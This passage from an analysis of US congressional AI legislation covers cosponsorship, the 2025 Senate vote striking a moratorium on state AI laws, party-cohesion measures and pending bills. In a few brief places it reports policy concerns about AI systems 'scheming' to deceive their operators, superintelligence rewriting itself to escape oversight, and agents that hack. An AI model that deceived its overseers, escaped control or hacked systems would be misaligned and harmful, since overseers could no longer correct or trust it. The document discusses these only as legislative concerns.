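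Members of Congress who sponsor a bill on AI risk do not necessarily believe everything it implies about that risk, and Hawley is the clearest example. His bill with Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to look for loss of control, for "scheming" by AI systems that deceive the people running them, and for superintelligence that might rewrite itself to escape oversight. But at a hearing on 30 September 2026 he said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. He wanted to hold the companies responsible "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world".

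His other bills fit that attitude. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). It would make developers liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into agents that they knew, or should have known, could hack. Because the bill covers small thefts of data as well as catastrophic attacks on hospitals or banks, counting it as a catastrophic-risk bill would misclassify a concern about negligence.

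The Risk Evaluation Act gives potential cosponsors several reasons to sign. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and serious damage to civil liberties and the job market. Senator Hawley's office emphasised national security, civil liberties and protections for workers in its press release for the bill, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Blackburn might have signed for any of these reasons, or because a colleague asked. The bill's breadth probably helps to attract signatures, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe.

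Studies of catastrophic risk would benefit from coding each bill by what would remain without its catastrophe provisions. The Risk Evaluation Act would still provide for tests of harm to workers and civil liberties. The FRONTIER Act would lose most of its purpose, so cosponsoring it is better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, although a few cosponsors may have joined mainly to override state laws. If Trahan introduces a version in 2027 that leaves stricter state laws in place, the Republicans who cosponsor it will have shown that preemption was not their only reason.

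### Bills that cosponsor counts miss

In its early stages, the most important Senate AI negotiation of 2026 had no sponsors or cosponsors to count because no bill had been introduced. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill about the gravest risks from AI. Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while" (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

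Five days later the senators were still debating the terms. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, describes a "duty of care" under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Government auditors could also test the products. The negotiators were considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. They had not settled what "reasonable" would mean or how much power the government would have. Crowell & Moring's account of frontier-safety legislation two months later does not mention the bill, which suggests that it had stalled or had not yet been made public.

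This bill would add no links to a cosponsorship network until someone introduced it. Yet a majority leader's months of work on a text are probably better evidence that it could pass than 11 signatures from the other chamber. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal, who had a finished bill, were still pressing their leaders for a vote in mid-September.

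Congress also passes much of its AI law inside larger bills. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analysed 147 AI-related documents that Congress had enacted, many of them sections of the yearly defence authorisation acts. Military and public-safety uses were the most common subject. A member can negotiate such a section of the defence bill with the committee, without gathering cosponsors for it. Low pass rates for stand-alone AI bills therefore understate how much Congress does about AI, especially on military uses.

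The Chip Security Act could become law as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In November 2026, members circulated language from it and other chip export bills for inclusion in the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. Competitiveness bills have an advantage here because limits on selling chips to China fit into a defence bill more easily than rules for testing American models do.

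House members who worry about AI safety have also begun to organise. Lau and colleagues report that the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started in November with more than two dozen members. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, chair it with Moran, the Republican behind the kill switch bill. The caucus plans to help write AI bills, so its members are the obvious people for sponsors to approach first in January.

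## The 99–1 Senate vote on state AI laws in July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Forty days earlier, the House had passed the same bill, with a moratorium in it, almost entirely along party lines. Both votes are poor guides to what members thought about AI, although the Senate's suggests the parties nearly all agreed and the House's suggests they were opposed.

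### How the moratorium reached the Senate floor

Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" that would hold back new AI rules, and cited a 1998 law on internet taxes as his model. Ted Cruz took up the idea at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing he chaired in May 2025, where he asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year pause on state regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't sure what that meant but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded good, and the others agreed.

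On 11 May Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium into his committee's part of the budget bill. It would have stopped states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, defended it by saying that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI, and that nobody wanted the moratorium to last the full ten years.

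Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium and lost by 24 votes to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce passes AI moratorium text despite mounting state opposition* (2025). The full House never voted on it separately. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove it, but the Rules Committee defeated her attempt, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. The House then passed the whole bill early on 22 May.

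Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule limits such bills to provisions about spending and revenue, and a bare ban on state laws might well have broken it. The Senate version instead required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund, part of a federal broadband programme. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that this version could stay in the bill, according to CFO Dive.

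Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the provision held $42 billion of broadband funding hostage, far more than the new $500 million. The wording of a later draft helps explain the dispute. It let the government cancel "grant funds awarded" to a state that took the new money and then broke the pause, without limiting the penalty to that money.

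Marsha Blackburn, who later cosponsored Hawley's AI testing bill, was the moratorium's most important Republican critic. Her home state, Tennessee, has a law called the ELVIS Act that bans using AI to mimic musicians' voices. Bloomberg's Birnbaum, Seddiq and Dennis reported that she had raised concerns that the moratorium would block it. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years. It exempted general laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

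The deal lasted about a day. Cantwell called it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. On Monday night, 30 June, Blackburn said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She then submitted an amendment with Cantwell, Susan Collins (R-Maine) and Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) to delete the entire provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

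By then the Senate was in the middle of a "vote-a-rama", an all-night series of votes on amendments to the budget bill. The Senate Press Gallery's log, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), records that Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m. He withdrew the compromise, blamed Blackburn's side for backing out, and suggested that the Senate adopt her amendment by voice vote because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn still asked for a roll call, which ran from 4:09 to 4:24.

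If she had accepted his offer of a voice vote, the moratorium would still have been defeated, but there would be no 99–1 count to cite. Later that morning, the Senate used a voice vote on an amendment requiring states to check sooner whether people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, had died. Its sponsor and the Democrat who responded to him agreed that nobody would oppose it.

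### Measuring unity with the Rice index

The roll call in the Congressional Record (2025) shows that every Democrat, both independents and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. Support was 98.1 per cent among Republicans and 100 per cent in the Democratic caucus, a party gap of 1.9 percentage points.

The Rice index measures how united one party is on one vote. It takes its name from Stuart Rice, an American sociologist who proposed it in the 1920s. If Y members of a party vote yes and N vote no, the index is

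Rice = |Y − N| / (Y + N).

The Rice index of party cohesion runs from 0, when a party splits evenly, to 1, when all its members vote the same way. On Blackburn's amendment, it was (52 − 1) / 53, or 0.96, for Republicans and 47 / 47, or 1, for the Democratic caucus. Each additional Republican dissenter would have lowered the Republican score by about 0.04.

The index has to be read alongside the party gap, because both parties can be perfectly united but on opposite sides. Two other votes from the same night show the difference.

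| Amendment | Republicans (yes–no) | Democratic caucus (yes–no) | Rice, Republicans | Rice, Democratic caucus | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn: remove the AI moratorium | 52–1 | 47–0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.9 points |
| Rosen: protect wind and solar tax credits | 0–53 | 47–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 points |
| Lee: end wind and solar tax credits | 21–32 | 0–47 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 39.6 points |

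The Senate voted on Jacky Rosen's amendment immediately after Blackburn's. The Rice scores for the two votes are almost the same, although the parties agreed on Blackburn's amendment and were completely opposed on Rosen's. Only Mike Lee's amendment, which would have ended the credits sooner, substantially divided Republicans.

### A vote that was already decided

Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had championed for weeks, although he had not changed his mind about state laws. In his speech a few minutes earlier, he said that the compromise "would have passed easily", that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement, and that its enemies included Communist China and liberal politicians such as California Governor Gavin Newsom. With the deal gone, he had little to gain from voting to keep a ten-year pause that was about to lose.

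Other Republicans who favored the moratorium were in the same position. Their votes could not have saved it, and voting to keep it would have put them on record against a measure that its supporters described as protecting children.

In these conditions, a yes vote is weak evidence that a senator opposed the moratorium. Suppose a Republican senator was equally likely to favour or oppose the moratorium, and that opponents always vote to remove it. If only 10 per cent of supporters would also vote to remove it while the result was in doubt, a yes vote would raise the probability that the senator opposed it from 50 to 91 per cent. But if 98 per cent of supporters would do so once the sponsor had given up, a yes vote would raise that probability only to 50.5 per cent.

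The number of Republicans who had opposed the moratorium beforehand is a better guide to the party gap, though it is incomplete. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, and News From The States reported before the vote that Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson were also expected to oppose it. Those five and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have made a majority of 52 to 48, with a party gap of about 91 points. More Republicans probably opposed the moratorium, since some would have kept quiet to avoid a quarrel with the White House. Even with 20 Republican opponents, the gap would have been 62 points.

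The same names cast some doubt on Cruz's claim that his compromise would have passed "easily". If Blackburn had supported the deal but the other four had joined every Democrat in voting against it, it would have failed by 49 to 51. To pass easily, it would have needed some of those four, who might have preferred a five-year pause to a ten-year one. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also reports that the compromise had momentum before Blackburn abandoned it. So Cruz may have been right that it would have passed, but he had reason to exaggerate the margin. Either way, the Senate was far more divided on Monday afternoon than the 99–1 vote at 4:24 the next morning suggested.

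Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in the budget bill, and his vote doesn't fit the usual pattern of party loyalty either. He did not speak in the short debate on the amendment, and later that day he was one of three Republicans who voted against the entire bill.

### The reasons senators gave

The table lists the main reasons that the moratorium's opponents gave around the time of the vote.

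| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Children's safety | Blackburn; parents whose children had died as a result of online harms |
| Artists' rights | Blackburn, on behalf of Tennessee's musicians and other performers |
| Consumer protection | Cantwell, who mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars |
| States' powers | Blackburn; Republican governors |
| Broadband money | Cantwell; some Republican senators |
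| Catastrophic risk | None of them |

Blackburn's floor speech was mostly about Congress's failure to pass its own laws. She said that states were the ones protecting children online and protecting entertainers from having their voices and images copied. Her press release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), added the more partisan complaint that technology companies might keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

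In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell presented the vote as a victory for state consumer protection laws and said she hoped for a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Republican opponents of the moratorium thought their states already had valuable AI rules and objected to risking popular internet grants.

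Many Republicans outside Congress objected on grounds that had little to do with AI. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter from a majority of Republican governors and afterwards praised Blackburn for defending states' rights, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The same states' rights argument could apply to a federal ban on state trucking laws.

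The moratorium's supporters did not discuss catastrophe either. Cruz spoke about China and about Democratic states using regulation to force "woke AI" on the country. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the moratorium imperative for national security. The debate therefore set present harms and states' powers against competitiveness.

A few senators may have been thinking about loss of control without mentioning it. Richard Blumenthal and Hawley, who both voted yes, introduced a bill on that subject three months later. The moratorium would have covered any state law on testing the most advanced models, so removing it mattered for catastrophic risk whatever the senators' motives. But only Cruz and Blackburn spoke in the five minutes before the vote, and nothing they said is evidence that the 99 senators who voted yes were worried about AI catastrophe.

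### The House vote on the whole bill

The House vote on 22 May is misleading in the opposite direction. The bill passed 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), which lists the vote under the previous legislative day. Republicans voted 215 to 2 in favour and Democrats 212 to 0 against. Excluding the present vote, the Rice index was 0.98 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats, and the party gap was 99.1 points.

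The party split in the House vote is weak evidence of disagreement over AI, because the moratorium was a small part of a bill that also extended trillions of dollars of tax cuts, reduced spending on Medicaid and paid for border security. A Democrat who supported the moratorium would have had to accept all of that to vote for the bill, and a Republican who opposed the moratorium would have had to reject the president's main legislation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but was objecting to the moratorium by June.

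The Republicans who withheld their votes also had reasons other than AI. Andy Harris of Maryland, who voted present, talked about the deficit and Medicaid. Two others missed the vote, and the Speaker said one of them had fallen asleep, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’*.

The House voted on the bill again after the Senate had removed the moratorium, which provides a rough test of how much the moratorium mattered. The bill passed on 3 July by 218 to 214, with all the Democrats and two Republicans against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*.

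| House vote | Moratorium in the bill? | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Yes | 215–2 | 0–212 | 99.1 points |
| 3 July 2025 | No | 218–2 | 0–212 | 99.1 points |

Removing the moratorium won over no Democrats, and the gap between the parties stayed the same to one decimal place. The Senate had also changed other parts of the bill, so comparing the two votes doesn't isolate the moratorium's effect. Still, it is hard to find evidence of members' views on AI in either vote.

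The House committee vote on Pallone's amendment probably exaggerates how many Republicans cared about the moratorium, even though the amendment concerned nothing else. It failed by 24 to 29, which fits a straight party-line vote, since the committee's best-attended votes that week came out at 24 to 30. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) shows that two other Democratic amendments to the same part of the bill also lost by 24 to 29, as did Pallone's motion to stop for the night and resume at 9 a.m. Because the vote on AI policy and the vote on stopping for the night divided the committee identically, party discipline is the most likely explanation for both. Republicans had decided to pass their text unchanged.

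The House moratorium applied to every state, while the Senate version was a funding condition that a state could in theory avoid by turning down the money. The change in the party gap between the two votes therefore doesn't measure how far Republicans had moved in forty days.

### Does the vote show support for AI safeguards?

There is a good case that the vote reflects real Republican opposition to the moratorium. Democrats had only 47 votes, so they needed Republicans to remove it, and they got them despite serious pressure. Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Lutnick and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, wanted it too. Cruz would not have spent the weekend bargaining with Blackburn if he had been sure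 of winning without her.

Opposition outside Congress was also broad. Cantwell's office counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the moratorium, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. On the other side, Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, favoured a pause, though his spokesman said he would prefer two to four years. None of them took part in the 4 a.m. Senate vote, so a wish to join the winning side doesn't explain their positions.

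Cruz's surrender shows at least that almost no Republican senator thought a ten-year moratorium was worth defending in public once it was going to lose. Republicans did not stay united behind it, though they were willing to cast other votes that night that could hurt them. All 53 opposed an amendment by Bernie Sanders to lower drug prices and add dental, hearing and vision care to Medicare, the health programme for older people, although Sanders said polls put public support above 80 per cent. Members who expect voters to punish them for siding with AI companies may well support safeguards later, whatever they privately believe.

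Voting to remove the moratorium, however, did not commit a senator to any particular safeguard. Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" first, naming the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Senators who wanted strict federal rules, state-by-state decisions or a better-written moratorium could all vote to remove this one, but they would disagree once someone proposed a specific rule.

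The abandoned compromise is better evidence than the roll call of what Republican critics would accept. Its exemptions for general laws did not cover laws aimed at catastrophic risk. A state that took the money would almost certainly have had to stop enforcing, for five years, any law requiring developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities, because the text paused "design, performance" and "documentation" requirements that applied specifically to AI. Blackburn accepted those terms for about a day, then rejected them, saying they did too little for children, artists and conservatives.

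Cruz withdrew the compromise before it came to a vote. A recorded vote on it would have been far more useful than the 99–1 vote, because it would have shown which Republicans were willing to suspend most state AI laws once children and musicians had some protection, and whether any Democrats would join them.

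## Other congressional votes on AI

The 119th Congress has held few recorded votes on AI apart from those on the moratorium. Most of the prominent ones concerned electricity use by data centres or permits to build them. The table covers votes up to 4 December 2026.

| Date | Measure | Where | Yes–no | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present harm** | | | | |
| April 2025 | Take It Down Act | House | 409–2 | At most about 1 point |
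| July 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Act | House committee | 52–0 | 0 |
| July 2026 | Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act | House committee | 44–0 | 0 |
| September 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Act | House | 417–3 | At most about 1.5 points |
| 30 September 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Act | Senate | 57–43 (needed 60) | 91.5 points |
| **Competitiveness** | | | | |
| July 2026 | Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act | House committee | 44–0 | 0 |
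| 9 November 2026 | Permitting bill, vote to advance | Senate | 73–25 | At most about 56 points |
| 1 December 2026 | Permitting bill, final passage | House | 249–176 | Roughly 70 to 75 points |
| **Preemption since July 2025** | None known | | | |
| **Catastrophic risk** | None known | | | |

NOTUS gives only the total vote on the Take It Down Act, but there were just two no votes, so the parties can't have differed by much. If both no votes came from one party, and about 205 of its members voted, 99 per cent of them supported the bill, compared with 100 per cent of the other party. The same reasoning limits the possible gap between the parties in the House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act.

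The Senate vote on that act was 57 to 43, with all but four Democrats opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members of the Democratic caucus, so every Republican voted yes and the Democratic caucus voted four in favor and 43 against.

The permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would speed up approval of power plants, pipelines, mines and data centres. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring, so at least 20 members of the Democratic caucus must have voted in favour. Only 15 Senate Democrats voted for the final bill, along with 46 House Democrats, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Some senators were apparently willing to debate the bill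 but not to pass it. Opponents objected to weaker environmental reviews and less consultation with Native American tribes, so the large party gap in the House is weak evidence of a partisan divide on AI.

The three unanimous committee votes are also weaker evidence of bipartisanship on AI than they appear. All three came from one session of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which approved 17 bills that day, 12 of them unanimously. Three bills picked at random from the 17 would all have been unanimous about a third of the time. The committee did divide on other subjects, approving a bill on health-care prices by 24 to 21.

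### Bills that passed one chamber

Several other AI bills have passed the House or the Senate. Steptoe's tracker, updated on 3 August 2026, gives the dates but not the vote counts, and some of the bills may have passed without a roll call.

| Bill | Lead sponsors' party | Passed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Safety Technology Act | Both | House, 14 July 2025 | Trial use of AI to track injuries from products |
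| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Republican | House, 19 November 2025 | Yearly assessments of terrorists' use of AI |
| DEFIANCE Act | Democratic | Senate, 13 January 2026 | Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes |
| AI for Main Street Act | Both | House, 20 January 2026 | AI training for small businesses |
| AI-WISE Act | Democratic | House, 20 January 2026 | Online lessons on AI for small businesses |
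| Small Business AI Advancement Act | Republican | House, 23 February 2026 | Federal guidance on using AI |
| SBA AI Utilization Act | Both | House, 23 June 2026 | Reports on the Small Business Administration's own use of AI |
| KIDS Act | Republican | House, 29 June 2026 | Children's online safety, including chatbots |

Two of these bills, the DEFIANCE Act and the AI-WISE Act, had only Democratic lead sponsors, yet each passed a chamber that Republicans control. Republican leaders could have blocked either bill, so this is decent evidence that few Republicans objected strongly. The evidence is stronger for the DEFIANCE Act, because it would create a new right to sue over sexual deepfakes, while the AI-WISE Act would add material for small businesses to a website.

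The four small-business bills are only loosely about competitiveness. They would help American firms use AI or require an agency to report on it, and none would restrict AI developers or affect trade with China. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* contrasts the Small Business AI Advancement Act with more contentious proposals to regulate AI, and takes its place on the floor schedule as a sign that leaders expected broad support. Members can vote for free training whether they want light or strict regulation.

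The KIDS Act is the most important of these bills for present harms. It would require chatbot companies to tell children that they are talking to a machine and that its advice does not come from a licensed professional. But those rules are part of a broad package on children's online safety, so even a full roll call would not separate members' views on chatbots from their views on the rest of the package.

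Committee votes on chatbots would isolate the question better, but Steptoe's tracker doesn't reliably show whether any took place. On 3 August it still listed Jay Obernolte's bill to establish a federal centre for AI security as "introduced", although the House Science Committee had advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The tracker gave the same label to the GUARD Act, the bill on age checks for chatbots, so the label doesn't rule out a committee vote on that bill.

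### Chip exports and the defence bill

Republicans and Democrats in Congress seem to agree more about selling chips to China than about almost any other competitiveness issue, but very little of this agreement appears in recorded votes. By early December 2026, negotiators had settled on three measures for the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require location checks, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

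Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three measures the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but neither chamber had voted on the finished package. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed all three measures, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsors the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

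A year earlier, negotiators had dropped a similar measure, Banks's GAIN AI Act, in the same kind of talks. It would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, successfully lobbied to remove it from the defence bill, with the White House's support. Because the measure was deleted in private, members never had to choose between Nvidia and Banks in a floor vote, and there is no record of who agreed to the deletion.

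These episodes suggest that the main dispute over chips has been between members of both parties on one side and the White House and Nvidia on the other. A measure of the party gap could miss such a dispute. Feelings about Nvidia changed sharply in November, after a scandal involving its chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues write that his return to the company strengthened the push for export controls, so some of the new support may reflect anger at one company rather than a settled view about AI.

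Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a vote on this one will be little evidence of members' views on chips, just as the House's vote on the 2025 budget bill was little evidence of their views on the moratorium. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, months before members circulated the revised chip language, so that vote isn't evidence of their views on the new text.

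### Preemption since July 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again after the 99–1 vote but did not get another recorded vote. They first sought a moratorium in the defence bill for 2026, but the final text did not include one. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, much as the Senate's moratorium would have done.

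Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes more attempts that year. In March the White House published a framework that called for a single national standard with a minimal burden on companies. A recorded vote on preemption took place outside Congress on 1 July, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws.

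Members of Congress also introduced bills on both sides of the question. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed a temporary moratorium, while Democrats proposed to repeal the president's order or deny it funding. In August, Steptoe listed all of these bills as only introduced. Their sponsors split by party, which suggests that the parties may disagree about preemption more than the Senate's 99–1 vote indicated, although a few sponsors don't necessarily represent their colleagues.

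The most serious attempt came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

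Trahan's later outline for the FRONTIER Act would change the kind of preemption. For example, if federal law gave developers seven days to report a serious incident and California gave them three, a federal ceiling would override California's rule. A federal floor would leave California's stricter rule in place but override a state rule that allowed 30 days.

The difference between a floor and a ceiling matters for interpreting any future vote. A Republican might accept the seven-day rule but vote against a bill that made it a floor, because companies would still face different rules in different states. A Democrat might accept the same rule but vote against a bill that made it a ceiling. Both would look like opponents of safety rules to a researcher who saw only their votes on final passage.

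Opinion outside Congress also cuts across party lines. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption but wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to the three-year clause, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His position shows how someone can support federal rules on the gravest dangers and still oppose a bill that combines them with preemption.

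### No recorded vote on catastrophic risk

Neither chamber appears to have held a recorded vote on a bill chiefly about catastrophic risk by 4 December 2026. Crowell & Moring reported on 18 November that the leading bills were all still pending. The FRONTIER Act had not had a committee hearing by mid-September, although eleven bills from the same package had cleared the House Science Committee over the summer. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described it as still under revision.

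Neither the committee's vote on the centre for AI security nor the House's vote on the terrorism bill should count as a vote on catastrophic risk. The committee's vote comes closest, since the centre would assess risks from AI systems, but the same bill would also promote American leadership in AI. The terrorism bill is relevant because terrorists might use AI to help kill large numbers of people, but it would only require reports on a threat that includes small attacks.

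Senators clashed publicly over the subject on 16 September, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model to give it a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy was not on Roe's list, but he clearly took a catastrophic-risk position, warning that AI that improves itself could end up beyond human control.

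Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and his objection alone was enough to stop the bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) attributes the block to the Senate as a whole. Paul thought the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, which suggests he thought they were worth investigating. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought it would cause further delay.

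About two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had also stalled by then, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce any bipartisan bill before the election.

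An objection to passing a bill by unanimous consent is poor evidence of how much opposition the bill faces, because one determined opponent can block it as easily as fifty can. Suppose each of a sponsor's 99 colleagues had a 3 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The bill would pass only 0.97⁹⁹ of the time, or about 5 per cent, even though on average 97 per cent of them would be content to let it pass. Real senators often let through bills they dislike, so bills pass more often than this example suggests.

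Votes therefore can't yet be used to measure partisanship on catastrophic risk. Republicans were on both sides of the argument over Kennedy's bill, so the lack of votes doesn't show that they have defeated the idea, nor does it show that the parties agree. Ideology scores calculated from roll calls can place Kennedy and Paul on a left–right scale, but they can't measure partisanship on this issue because they include no vote on whether AI needs a kill switch.

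Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said that the parts of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. That vote would have mixed the safety rules with research funding, teacher training and preemption. A vote on an amendment to remove only the government's power to suspend a dangerous model would be much more informative, especially if nobody knew beforehand which side would win. Members would have fewer unrelated reasons to support or oppose it.

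### How leaders choose what reaches a vote

Recorded votes are a skewed sample, partly because members can demand a roll call and partly because the majority party's leaders largely decide what each chamber considers. Those leaders tend to choose bills that will pass easily or embarrass the other party, and they have much less reason to schedule a bill that divides their own members.

House leaders often bring up bills under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If all 433 members in the later House count had voted, a bill would have needed 289 votes, so 218 united Republicans would still have needed 71 votes from other members. Bills with little cross-party support seldom come up this way because they would fail, so the votes that do take place under suspension make Congress look more bipartisan than it is.

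The choice of bills can greatly affect the average party gap on AI votes. Suppose a hypothetical Congress votes on 20 AI bills. Eight have almost universal support and a party gap of 2 points, six divide the majority party and have a gap of 20 points, and six set the parties against each other and have a gap of 90 points. The average gap over all 20 bills is about 34 points.

If the leaders hold votes on four of the popular bills and one of the partisan ones, the average gap is about 20 points. If they choose one popular bill and four partisan ones, it is 72 points, even though the members' opinions are the same. Neither set includes a bill that divides the majority party. After the argument between Kennedy and Paul, bills on catastrophic risk look likely to do that while Republicans hold the majority.

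Congress also had little time left to vote on a serious AI bill before the election. Concern about AI surged in September 2026, but the House left in the middle of that month, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign. Leaders expected both chambers to be away for all of October. Saxena quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying on 17 September, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

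The Emerging Technology Observatory found that most of the 147 AI-related measures Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from defence authorisation acts. If "most" means at least 74, and five annual defence acts became law in that period, each act contained about 15 or more AI measures on average. Each chamber passed each year's measures in one final vote, together with hundreds of pages on other subjects.

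Those 147 measures attracted so little attention partly because most of them ordered studies, funded research or training, or brought experts together, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. At least one addressed a possible catastrophe by requiring a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. If it passed as part of a defence act, as most of the measures did, a member's vote for that act would be almost no evidence of whether the member feared such an attack.

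### One bill, two opposite votes

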